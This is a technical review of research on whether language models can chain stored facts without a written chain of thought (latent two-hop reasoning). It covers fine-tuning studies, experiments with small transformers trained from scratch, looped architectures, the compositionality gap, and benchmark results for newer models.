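Llama also succeeded without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts about Russ and Hay, mixed with facts about ten other couples. As in the reversal experiments, the model does not need to retrieve a fact from its weights if it can attend to that fact in the prompt. But Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt includes distracting premises.

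### An invented fact and a familiar one

In the last experiment, only the first fact was new to the model. Balesni and colleagues built 17 datasets of about 20 facts each. Each fact links a fictional person to something real, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama on these facts alone and relied on pretraining for the second fact, such as that Martin Odersky created Scala. No text connects Nadia with Odersky, so the model cannot have memorised who created her favourite language.

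Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the familiar ones, but it answered only roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without a chain of thought. It would have answered about 65% if it had succeeded whenever it knew the second, familiar fact, so it answered less than a third of the questions for which it knew both facts. Accuracy also varied widely between subjects. Still, its loss was much lower on the correct answers than on shuffled ones, which a model could not achieve by guessing popular answers.

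This is the best evidence for reuse in these experiments. Llama learned the fact about Odersky and Scala in pretraining, before anyone invented Nadia, yet it could use that fact to answer a question about her. This fine-tuning included no two-hop questions, whereas 450 demonstrations had not been enough to get the model to chain the facts about Russ and Hay.

The result also changed the paper. The first version, from November 2024, was titled *The Two-Hop Curse* and did not include this experiment. It argued that language models lack a general capability for latent composition, and suggested that this might be a fundamental limitation like the reversal curse. The 2025 version says that they are "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning. Its title refers to lessons instead of a curse, and one of those lessons is that an artificial experiment can produce a failure that would not occur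 under normal training.

### A name to say and an entity to use

Both versions of the paper explain the failures by suggesting that the representation of Hay that makes the network output the word "Hay" may differ from the one that a second lookup needs as input. This mismatch is the wrong-format failure from the table of Ana and Ben, and also the inconsistency that Wang and Sun blamed for the reversal curse.

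The hypothesis alone doesn't explain why Scala works better than Hay, since the model learned both as answers during fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues call the difference surprising and don't explain it. One possibility is that pretraining had already aligned the model's representations of Scala as an answer and as a cue, because Scala appears in both roles in many texts. Hay, as a person, appeared in two facts and at most one two-hop question. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) gives this idea some support, since small transformers learned to chain synthetic facts when they were also trained to map each bridge entity to itself.

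Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested the hypothesis more directly on a benchmark of fictional people and real entities from the same project. Besides the usual training on each new fact, Shi added a term that applies to a description such as "Nadia's favourite programming language":

L(read) = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the fine-tuned model's vector at the end of the description, in a chosen layer. The target e is the vector that the original model forms in the same layer when it reads "This is about Scala". The term pushes h towards e, so that the model represents the description more like the name. Another term keeps the vectors for descriptions of other people from changing. The table gives accuracy on 1,380 two-hop questions answered without a chain of thought.

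| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| Embed lens | 17% | 11% |
| Logit lens | 22% | 20% |
| Matching the state from reading the name | 49% | 41% |
| Second question with the real entity named | 67% | 66% |

The last row shows how often each model could recall the second fact, so it serves as a ceiling. Shi applied all three extra objectives at the same position and layer, so the gain depends on the target vector and cannot come merely from practice with the description. The models could evidently use most of the familiar facts in a new chain once the bridge entity was in a suitable format. A modular entry should behave this way, although ordinary fine-tuning did not produce that format. The test covers only entities that a model had already learned, so it does not explain the failure with two invented facts.

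### Friends, enemies and composed sentences

Fine-tuning adds facts to a model after most of its learning is done, and perhaps the model has to learn to chain facts earlier. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, therefore trained small models from scratch on 100,000 synthetic people. They extended Allen-Zhu and Li's synthetic biographies by giving each person a friend and an enemy, so that they could ask when someone's friend was born. As in the earlier work, each person had five biographies with different wording and order, so that the models would store each person's facts under that person's name.

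Karmim and colleagues divided the people into two halves, and nobody had a friend or an enemy in the other half. For the first half, the pretraining text included both ordinary biographies and composed facts, which combine two steps. For the second, held-out half, it included only the biographies. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on questions about three-quarters of the first half and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the held-out people.

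A model pretrained without composed facts could reach 97% accuracy on single facts about the held-out people but answer only 1% of the two-hop questions. Models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all scored the same. The researchers then tried adding nine kinds of text, some written as English sentences and others as structured records that label the entity, relation and value. Some named the friend, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", and others left the name out. The table shows two-hop accuracy for the smallest model.

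| Additional pretraining text | People in composed text | Held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| Records of single facts | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sentences without the friend's name | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Sentences with the name | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Records without the name | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Records with the name | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Records with and without the name | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Sentences with and without the name | 0.68 | 0.01 |
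| Sentences and records, with and without the name | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| All of these | 0.71 | 0.01 |

No format helped with the held-out people. A model of similar size with a newer architecture showed the same pattern, and its best score for people in composed text was 0.78. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the extra text creates "entity-specific associations rather than a reusable composition logic".

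Their evidence may support an even more pessimistic reading, in which the models did not compose facts for anyone. A sentence that leaves out the friend's name, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", states the answer to the two-hop question. The model can store it as one more fact about Marcus, without using any fact about Delia. If the sentence does name her, the model can predict "Ashford" from "Delia Crane", whose birthplace it has already stored, and learns nothing new about Marcus. This would explain why sentences with the name did not help by themselves, and it is the same effect as in the biographies with a fixed order.

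Two other results also suggest this. The smallest model scored 0.76 on two-hop questions overall, but only 0.60 on those where it could answer both single questions. A model that chained facts should do better when it has learned both. The two scores may come from different fine-tuning runs, so this comparison is only suggestive. The models also scored 0.01 or 0.02 on three-hop questions, even about people in composed text. Models with a general method for taking a second step might have managed a third at least sometimes.

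Small transformers can learn to compose facts, though. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models from scratch, and the models learned to answer questions with two, three or four hops. The amount of training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers grew linearly. Also, the facts about the held-out people in the friends experiment never served as the second step of a chain, and Zhang and colleagues found that success depends on this specific kind of exposure.

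A need to store facts twice could help explain the dependence on exposure. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* reports evidence that a transformer must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but not to answer them with a chain of thought. This agrees with the construction by Ravfogel and colleagues, which puts copies of a lookup table in several layers. Training on ordinary biographies does not favour learning a second copy of anyone's birthplace. The study also found that very small models can get stuck memorising two-hop answers one by one, even when they would perform better by composing the facts. This is a risk with models of 124 million parameters.

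### Training on documents side by side

If facts combine more easily when they share a document, the way developers arrange training text might also matter. Developers commonly pack several documents into each training sequence to avoid wasting space. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) studied this practice in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, using Wikipedia articles from two sets of multi-hop questions. They continued training Llama and Gemma models on the articles, either one per sequence or packed together, and then taught the models to answer the questions from memory. They drew each pack from the articles listed for one question, so the two articles a model needed could end up next to each other.

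Training on packs of articles helped, but larger packs were not always better. Llama 3.2 3B correctly answered 56.7% of the questions in one set after training on single articles, 66.9% after training on packs of four and 62.6% after packs of ten. Most of the advantage disappeared when the model could not attend to one article while processing another. Simply putting more articles in each training step did not have the same effect.

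However, the benefit depended on changing which articles appeared together. With packs of two, Gemma 2 2B scored 63.7% when the researchers made new packs for each pass through the data. When they kept the first packs throughout, it scored 57.0%, slightly below the 58.6% for single articles, and it misremembered the content of articles about three times as often. A fixed neighbour may become part of the cue for recalling an article, like the fixed sentence order in the biographies. If the neighbours change, the title is the only reliable cue.

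The study uses "latent" for facts that come from a model's memory. Its models wrote out the relevant articles before they answered, so they could chain the facts in that text. The results therefore concern recall, including choosing which articles to recall, and provide little evidence about composition inside the network. They suggest that co-occurrence can affect two-hop scores without giving a model any new ability to chain facts.

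### Fine-tuned facts and small models

The experiment with Russ and Hay uses modern language models but adds the facts by fine-tuning. The experiment with friends and enemies adds them during pretraining but uses tiny models. Neither shows how a large model represents the facts it learned from ordinary text.

Balesni and colleagues defend their use of fine-tuning by noting that the reversal curse appears in both fine-tuned and pretrained models. But two kinds of storage could share one weakness and differ in other ways, and the results with Scala suggest that some difference matters. That difference could lie in the facts or in the entities. Hay was a new person with hardly any connections, so the experiment may measure the effect of unfamiliar entities more than the effect of learning facts separately. A useful comparison, which the paper does not include, would reverse the mixed experiment,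 so that a familiar first fact leads to a familiar entity with an invented attribute. Failure on this test would show that models cannot use fine-tuned facts as a second step even when they know the bridge entity well.

Karmim and colleagues expect their result to hold at any scale, because more parameters cannot make up for missing training text. They also cite earlier work in which the gap between single facts and two-hop questions persisted up to 175 billion parameters. But they compared models only up to 774 million parameters, and the training text without composed facts had only 60 million distinct tokens, repeated about 650 times during training. Ordinary pretraining text is far more varied, and it incidentally mentions related facts together. The researchers acknowledge that this natural co-occurrence might replace deliberately composed sentences.

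A comparison by Balesni and colleagues suggests that larger models have a smaller gap on real-world facts, but with such facts a model may again have memorised the answers. A developer could avoid both problems by planting invented facts in a large model's pretraining text, spreading them over many varied documents and keeping the two halves of each chain in separate documents.

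## What goes wrong inside the network when chaining fails?

The causes of failed chaining are easiest to trace in small transformers trained from scratch, because researchers can examine them at every stage of training. Most of these studies use meaningless symbols for entities and relations and follow a design from 2024.

### Chaining that comes late

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 relations to randomly chosen others, for a total of 40,000 facts. The model trained on every fact by itself. It also trained on two-hop questions that used only 95% of the facts (the chained facts). The other 5% (the standalone facts) appeared only by themselves.

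The training data contained 7.2 two-hop questions for every chained fact. The model had learned this data almost perfectly after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new questions about chained facts had not exceeded 9.2% by then. That accuracy came close to 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call such delayed success grokking. On questions that combined two standalone facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

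Each question in this design has three tokens, such as "Ana, spouse, birthplace". To see how the model answered, Wang and colleagues swapped in vectors from questions with a different token at one position and checked whether the output changed. After the late improvement, the lower layers looked up Ana's spouse, and by layer 5 the vector at "spouse" represented Ben. The layers above combined it with the vector at "birthplace" to produce Oslo. Before the improvement, Ben could already be read from the vector at "spouse", but swapping that vector had little effect on the answer. The model had probably memorised each training question's answer as a whole and learned the second lookup only later.

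Wang and colleagues explain the change by what each method has to store. Memorising requires storing 40,000 facts and the answers to 273,600 questions, or 313,600 items in total. Chaining requires at most 80,000, because the lower layers store every fact once and the upper layers store a second copy of only those facts that serve as a second step. Weight decay favours the method that stores less, and stronger weight decay did make the improvement come sooner. Raising the ratio of two-hop questions to facts had the same effect, but adding entities at the same ratio did not.

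This also explains the failure on standalone facts. No training question requires the upper layers to look up a standalone fact, so training does not favor storing a copy in those layers.

A second task gives good evidence that a model can reuse facts it learned only in isolation. The model learned values such as people's ages, together with comparisons such as which of two people is younger. A tenth of the values never appeared in a comparison during training, yet after long training the model could compare those too. It looked up both values in parallel in the lower layers and compared them in higher layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. Chaining is harder because the second lookup needs the result of the first, and by the time that result is available, the signal has passed the layers that hold the second fact.

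### The second fact decides

Wang and colleagues tested pairs of chained facts and pairs of standalone facts, but not mixed pairs, so they could not say which step caused the failure. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) added the two mixed cases, and Zhang and colleagues repeated all four cases in a model of the same size. The table gives their results after very long training.

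| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chained | Chained | about 100% |
| Standalone | Chained | above 80%, but only in a later phase of training |
| Chained | Standalone | almost 0% |
| Standalone | Standalone | almost 0% |

The model succeeds whenever the second fact has served as a second step in training. Ye and colleagues confirmed this by removing certain facts from that position only. The model still saw these facts on their own and as first steps in other questions, but it consistently failed on new questions that used them as the second step after another chained fact. Its performance on other questions did not change. The model also learned to use a fact as a second step earlier if the fact appeared in that position more often.

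The exposure can come from a different pair of facts. If Ana's spouse is Ben and training includes "Where was Ana's spouse born?", the model can later use Ben's birthplace, Oslo, to answer where Dev's brother was born when that brother is also Ben. It can do this even though no training question combined Dev's relationship to Ben with Ben's birthplace. Within the upper layers, then, a stored fact behaves much like a modular entry, since any chain that reaches Ben can use it. This counts against the idea that the model merely links Ana to Oslo.

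Standalone facts can work as first steps because a transformer processes text from left to right. At "Ana, spouse", the model has no information yet about whether another relation follows, so it forms the same vector for a direct question and for the start of a chain. Whatever it has learned about Ana's spouse from the single fact is therefore available in the chain. But this success depended on the training mixture. It appeared when 80% of the facts were chained, but not at 50% or 30%. It also disappeared when Ye and colleagues stopped training the model on the chained facts individually, although the two-hop questions still used them.

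Ye and colleagues call the success on standalone first steps illusory because it is a side effect of training on single facts, not a general skill. That seems too harsh. If a stored fact works in a computation that training never used it in, the model is reusing that fact, whatever made this possible. But the reuse does not extend to later steps, since in three-hop questions the model could handle a standalone fact only in the first position.

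### One representation of Ben

For the upper layers to use one entry about Ben in every chain, they have to receive the same representation of him whether he is Ana's spouse or Dev's brother. Zhang and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. The model reads a two-hop question from its training data, such as "Ana, spouse, birthplace".
2. The researchers remove the vector for Ben from layer 5 at "spouse".
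3. They put in the layer-5 vector that the model forms for Ben when it reads the single fact "Dev, brother".
4. They check whether the model still answers "Oslo".

Early in training, the swap usually made the answer wrong. Later, it succeeded increasingly often when the replacement came from a chained fact, and accuracy on new questions about chained facts rose at the same time. Replacements from standalone facts began to work later, when the model also began to correctly answer questions with a standalone first step. Replacing Ben's vector with random noise lowered accuracy, which shows that the model relies on that vector.

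Ye and colleagues swapped vectors between questions with different second relations. Inserting Ben's vector into a question about somebody's employer should make the model name Ben's employer. The swap worked best in the middle layers at the position of the first relation, and rarely worked before the model had learned to chain. The vector therefore represents Ben himself, not just the answer to the question it came from.

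Being able to read the bridge entity from the network is a poor guide to whether the model can use it. Ye and colleagues multiplied the layer-5 vector by the output matrix and recovered the right entity from chained facts in 92.1% of cases while the model was still only memorising. The emergence of a common format for the entity across contexts tracked the growth in accuracy much more closely. A common format was not sufficient, though, since in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and in the three-hop experiments it settled early and the ability to chain developed more slowly.

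In another experiment, they removed all the single statements of chained facts and kept the two-hop questions. At first the model could answer some direct questions about the missing facts, but it lost this ability while its chaining kept improving. It had learned to represent Ben in a form that the upper layers could use as a cue but could not turn into his name. Balesni and colleagues suspected that their failures came from the opposite mismatch, in which the model can name Ben but can't use its representation of him as a cue.

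### Upper layers that pass the answer on

The test with swapped vectors suggests that the lower layers work correctly even when the second fact is standalone. The upper layers then fail because they have to look up the second fact, which training on that fact alone never teaches them to do. Given "Ben, birthplace", the lower layers look up Oslo, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. Given "Ana, spouse, birthplace", the lower layers find Ben, and the upper layers have to look up his birthplace.

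Zhang and colleagues checked this division of labour in two ways. First, they tried to predict the final vector from the layer-5 vector with a single matrix. For single facts the fit was almost perfect, as one would expect if the layers above only translate a finished answer. For two-hop questions it was much worse. They also blocked attention in three layers at a time:

- For single facts, blocking attention from the relation to the entity did serious damage in the lower layers but had only a minor effect in layers 6 to 8.
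- For two-hop questions, blocking attention from the second relation to the first had almost no effect in the lower layers, but in layers 6 to 8 it reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

They conclude that training on single facts teaches the upper layers to output an answer but not to reason with it. This cannot be a general inability, however, because the same layers look up the chained facts without difficulty. These layers lack only the particular facts that training never required them to look up. Put this way, the explanation agrees with the one from 2024.

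Another experiment supports this more directly. After ordinary training, Zhang and colleagues trained only layers 6 to 8 on the standalone facts. These layers received vectors for the entity and the relation, in the format that layer 5 produces during a chain, instead of words. The model saw no two-hop questions about the standalone facts, yet its accuracy improved substantially on both kinds of question that had failed. The rest of the network could already use the facts once they were supplied in the right place and format.

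### Running the same layers twice

A more efficient fix is to give the upper and lower layers the same weights. In a looped transformer with eight layers, layers 5 to 8 are a second pass through layers 1 to 4. If layer 3 stores Ben's birthplace, layer 7 stores it too. The first pass can turn "Ana, spouse" into Ben, and the second can look up where he was born. Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that sharing weights let their model chain standalone facts, although the model took much longer to learn this than to chain the others.

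Sharing weights solves the problem of where the fact is stored, but the fact's key must also match. Layer 5 now has the weights of layer 1, which normally receives the embedding of a name, so the vector for Ben at the end of the first pass must resemble the vector for Ben as an input. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between Ben as a bridge entity in layer 5 and Ben as an input in layer 1 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated). It was about 0 in the ordinary transformer and 0.81 in the looped one. Looping thus also removes the inconsistency between an entity's representations as an answer and as a cue, which Wang and Sun blamed for the reversal curse.

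The next table shows the accuracy of looped GPT-type models on symbols and on natural-language questions made from Wikidata5M, a collection of real-world facts.

| First fact | Second fact | Symbols | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained | Chained | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Standalone | Chained | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Chained | Standalone | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Standalone | Standalone | 0.84 | 0.66 |

(An appendix gives about 80% for the second row and 60% for the last with symbols, so the exact scores seem to depend on the run or on the number of layers. Deeper looped models did better.)

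Zhang and colleagues also tried to imitate the effect without sharing weights. After each pass through the data, they trained the upper four layers separately on all the facts, using ordinary embeddings as inputs. Accuracy on questions with a chained first fact and a standalone second fact rose from almost 0% to nearly 100%. But accuracy on questions with a standalone first fact and a chained second fact fell from over 80% to about 6%. Storing a separate copy of the facts in the upper layers can therefore repair the second step, but training the two halves of a network on the same facts in different ways can disrupt the first step.

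*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports experiments on another transformer with shared weights, in which the route for chaining already existed before the late improvement. Grokking then consisted of connecting memorised facts to that route. Even with shared weights, a grokked model did not necessarily transfer its ability to new facts as the researchers had expected.

### Counting copies in bits

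If ordinary transformers need a second copy of each fact for chaining, they should need more parameters. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* tests this prediction by measuring how much a model has to store, without looking for the copies.

Suppose there are 1,024 people, each with four relations to people chosen at random. Since log₂ 1,024 = 10, it takes 10 bits to specify one person, so the facts contain 1,024 × 4 × 10 = 40,960 bits. Each person has 4 × 4 = 16 possible two-hop questions. There are three ways a model could answer all the questions. The last column assumes that the model can store two bits per parameter, a limit Allen-Zhu and Li measured in earlier work.

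| Method | Bits to store | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of each fact, used for both steps | 40,960 | 20,480 |
| Two copies of each fact, one for each step | 81,920 | 40,960 |
| A separate answer to every question | 163,840 | 81,920 |

If a model with 25,000 parameters answered every question correctly, it would have to be using one copy of each fact for both steps. If models needed about 41,000 parameters, two copies would be the better explanation. (The example leaves out the people's names, which also take up space.)

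The experiments used transformers with between 250,000 and 15 million parameters and up to 250,000 invented people, each with 17 relations and four other attributes. From each model's remaining errors, the researchers calculated how many bits it must have stored under each of the three methods. The two-copy assumption put the models close to two bits per parameter and fitted much better than either alternative. When the models wrote out the intermediate step, which lets the second lookup start again from the first layer, the results were closer to what one copy would require.

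The inference is indirect because it tests assumptions about capacity and method at the same time. In the same set-up, models that learned only single facts stored about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of two, so the two-bit benchmark is uncertain. The researchers also trained classifiers to find the bridge entity inside the network, but these did no better on models that could chain facts than on models that had memorised their answers. This is less surprising given Ye and colleagues' experiments, in which the entity was readable long before the model could use it.

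Tests on new questions give the bit count some independent support. The researchers removed seven components from the two-hop training questions, such as a particular person as the first entity or a particular fact as the second step. Models that answered directly could handle new combinations of facts only if each fact had appeared in the same position during training. Models that wrote out their reasoning always handled second facts they had never seen in a chain, but they were less reliable when other components had been removed.

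One result from the bit-counting study conflicts with the four-way test. In the bit-counting study, a fact that had never served as a first step could not start a chain either, whereas the models of Zhang and colleagues eventually learned to use such facts. The bit-counting networks were close to their capacity limits, which may have left no room for this later phase, but no experiment has compared the two set-ups directly.

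### Early and late storage in a pretrained model

All of these networks learned from repetitive artificial data. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, in *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, looked for a similar division in OLMo 7B, which had learned from ordinary text. They fine-tuned it on facts about 20 invented people in one of two set-ups:

- The new fact is the first step. The model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and then has to say which language people in his city speak. It already knows the language of Tokyo.
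- The new fact is the second step. The model learns that a city is associated with John Doe and then has to name the person associated with the city where a certain landmark stands. It already knows where the landmark is.

In the second set-up, a familiar fact leads to a familiar entity with a new attribute. Balesni and colleagues did not include this comparison.

To find out which layers held the new facts, Feng and colleagues restored the original weights in some layers after fine-tuning. In other runs they froze those layers before fine-tuning, so the model had to learn the facts in other layers. The table gives the average rank of the right answer, where 0 is perfect and guessing among 20 candidates gives about 9.5.

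| Layers with their original weights | New first fact: recall | New first fact: two-hop | New second fact: recall | New second fact: two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First two-thirds, restored afterwards | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last third, restored afterwards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| First two-thirds, fixed throughout | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
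| Last third, fixed throughout | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

The last two rows are the most informative. With the first two-thirds of the layers fixed, the model learned perfectly where John Doe lives, but it could hardly use this to work out the language of his city. With the last third fixed, it learned perfectly who was associated with each city, but it could hardly use that as a second step. Asking the model for either fact directly would not have revealed these problems. Facts in the earlier layers support the first step of a chain and those in the later layers support the second, as the experiments with symbols suggested.

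The result may also help explain why Balesni and colleagues could not fix chaining by training layers in order. They put the second facts in layers 12 to 24 of a 32-layer model, mostly below the last third. But they used a different model and an unfamiliar bridge entity, so this explanation is only one possibility.

OLMo did better than the small transformers at using new facts as second steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on a single fact made it fairly usable in that role, with an average rank of 1.80, although no two-hop question had included it. Fine-tuning apparently wrote the facts into both early and late layers. Pretraining may also have taught the late layers to take cities as cues, so that a new fact about Tokyo could use an existing route. The small transformers never developed such a route for their 2,000 standalone facts. The test was modest, with 20 candidates and fixed wording, but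 it shows that a fact does not always have to appear as a second step in training before the model can use it as one.

### How a model learns to read its facts

Feng and colleagues next asked where such routes come from. They taught OLMo two invented relations, "dax", which links people to cities, and "wug", which links them to animals. Each city was paired with an animal, so if Tokyo's animal was the tiger and John Doe dax Tokyo, then John Doe wug the tiger. The model learned both relations for 80 people, and then only the cities of 20 new people.

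The model could infer the new people's animals if it had learned the earlier group's cities before their animals, or both together. It could not if it had learned the animals first, even though it knew the same facts about the earlier group by the end. The researchers suggest that a model learns to read a stored fact when it trains on a consequence of something it already knows. If the consequence comes first, the model has no stored fact to read and has to memorise the consequence as a separate fact.

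They also tried to transplant this ability. They took the weight change from learning the animals after the cities and added it to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animals that followed from the different cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. The rank of the original animals also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30, so the change carried over some memorised answers. But the improvement was larger for answers that neither set of weights had learned from training. The model's learned ability to read facts was at least partly separable from the facts themselves, which is close to what modular storage requires.

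### Depth and role

The experiments suggest that a transformer can reuse a fact only at the depth and in the role that training has prepared it for. A fact in the lower layers can answer direct questions, start a chain or take part in a comparison. To complete a chain, the model needs the fact in the upper layers, in an entry that responds to the bridge entity's internal representation. Training on chains can put it there, and so can fine-tuning if the network already has a suitable route. Otherwise, the second step cannot reach the stored fact.

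This bears on Karmim and colleagues' experiment with friends and enemies. Held-out people had friends and enemies only in their own half, so composed text covered neither step of the test questions about them, and the experiment cannot show which step needed that exposure. If the models had learned to chain facts at all, which is doubtful, questions about a held-out person with a friend in the other half should have been easier, because the second fact would already have appeared as a second step in composed text.

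Some evidence suggests that depth limits larger pretrained models too. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), researchers took vectors from later layers of models that had failed a two-hop question and fed them back into earlier layers. This often produced the right answer, so the models had stored the facts they needed but had finished the first step too late to use them. But for longer chains, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes behaviour in large models that is hard to explain if each step has its own group of layers in strict order. It proposes that models instead recall several candidate entities with different probabilities and use attention to extract the relevant one.

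## How far do large pretrained models compose the facts they know?

Small transformers could use a fact as the second step of a chain only if training had prepared it for that position. Large models are trained on far more varied text, which mentions a country like France in many settings, so their facts may be easier to combine. This is hard to test because researchers seldom know what text such a model was trained on, and it may have memorised the answer.

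### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced the standard measure in 2022, when they tested GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those where it answers both single questions correctly:

gap = (both facts right, two-hop answer wrong) / (both facts right)

If a model knows both facts needed for each of 200 two-hop questions but answers only 120 of them correctly, its compositionality gap is 40%. The measure leaves out questions whose facts the model doesn't know, so a large gap suggests that the model has trouble accessing facts it has stored. Larger GPT-3 models improved faster on single-hop questions than on two-hop ones, so the gap did not shrink.

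The gap has shrunk somewhat since then. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, averaged it over four tasks. Two use facts, such as going from a book to its author's birth year. The other two are translating a word's antonym into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion. In OLMo 2, it fell from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion.

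These figures probably overstate how hard it is to compose facts. The prompts gave ten examples of inputs and outputs but never named the relations, so the models also had to work out the task. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction, the gap fell more steeply with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it. The gap was smaller but still present in reasoning models, which can write out the intermediate step. It was 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. Some of the errors must therefore have causes other than a failure of latent composition.

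### Keeping shortcuts out

Shortcuts, such as a learned link between a celebrity and the capital of the celebrity's country, make the gap look smaller than it is. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, searched a public training corpus for the questions that Press and colleagues had used. For 85% of them, the person and the answer appeared together in at least one document. The share was 100% for capitals but 21% for the Urdu name of the person's country.

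They then built a dataset of 7,232 questions, called SOCRATES, and a scoring procedure to block such shortcuts:

- The first entity and the answer never appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora.
- A correct answer doesn't count if the model also gives it when the question leaves out the first entity, for example by asking about "the person" instead of naming someone.
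- A response doesn't count if it states the bridge entity or lists several candidate answers.

The researchers tested 41 models and measured latent composability, which is one minus the compositionality gap after these exclusions. The table shows the results for the two best models.

| Bridge entity | Questions in the dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
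| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The same models look very good or very bad at composing facts, depending on the row. The overall score is low mainly because 96% of the questions go through a year, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year somebody was born. The high score comes from a small set of 166 questions, 101 of which ask for the national anthem of a university's country. Still, a model that could not combine separately stored facts should not get more than 80% of these questions right.

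Average composability was about three times as high on a dataset with nearly the same mix of relations but no controls against shortcuts. With a written chain of thought, GPT-4o reached 92.8% on the controlled questions, and its scores no longer depended much on the type of bridge entity. So it knew the facts about years and understood the questions, but it usually could not combine the facts without writing out the steps.

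Yang and colleagues suggest that models may have seen facts about countries together, or in composed form, more often during pretraining. This would agree with the experiments on small transformers. Writers often refer to a country through something in it, but seldom refer to a year as the one in which a certain person was born. A lack of space for second copies is a less likely explanation, because the Nobel Prize in Literature is little more than a century old and its full list of winners is short.

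The model may also fail at the first step. In Mistral 7B, the researchers copied the vector at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" into another prompt to test what it represented. This produced the right bridge entity more often for descriptions of countries than for descriptions of years, so the model may never have formed a usable representation of the year on many of the year questions.

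For most models, a search of public text can only approximate their training data. OLMo 7B is an exception because its developers released all its training data in order. For 110 two-hop questions, it knew both single facts at some point in pretraining and did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned both single facts first. No training sequence had contained both the first entity and the answer. The success rate is low, but this is unusually clean evidence that ordinary pretraining can produce some latent composition.

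### Two and three hops in newer models

Those models date from 2024 or earlier. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested newer models on facts they already knew from pretraining. To limit shortcuts, he combined facts in ways that ordinary text is unlikely to. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

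| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

We can't compare these scores directly with those on SOCRATES, because the questions and scoring differ. But the Tesla example goes through a number, as the difficult questions about years do, so success is not limited to familiar bridge entities like countries. These figures do not cover the newer models released since January.

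The three-hop scores are especially informative. A two-hop question requires the model to pass one result on to another lookup, and a three-hop question requires it to do so twice. If each of these transfers succeeded independently at the two-hop rate, the three-hop scores should be:

Gemini 3 Pro: 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

Claude Opus 4: 0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 0.10

The actual scores, 0.34 and 0.07, are close to this. By contrast, the best model that Karmim and colleagues trained on composed facts scored 0.78 on two-hop questions and 0.01 on three-hop ones, as we would expect if it had memorised the two-hop answers. The calculation is rough, because it covers only two models and treats all questions as equally hard, but it suggests that Gemini 3 Pro has a method for taking a further step and does not rely only on memorised answers.

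Greenblatt also found that accuracy rose considerably in the strongest models when he repeated the question or added filler text after it, such as a sequence of numbers. The scores above include filler. Neither change supplies facts or adds layers, so the model still cannot use an entry that sits too low in the network to receive the bridge entity. The extra positions might give the model more chances to do the same lookups in parallel. The weights did not change, so some of the failures without filler cannot have been due to missing facts or missing copies.

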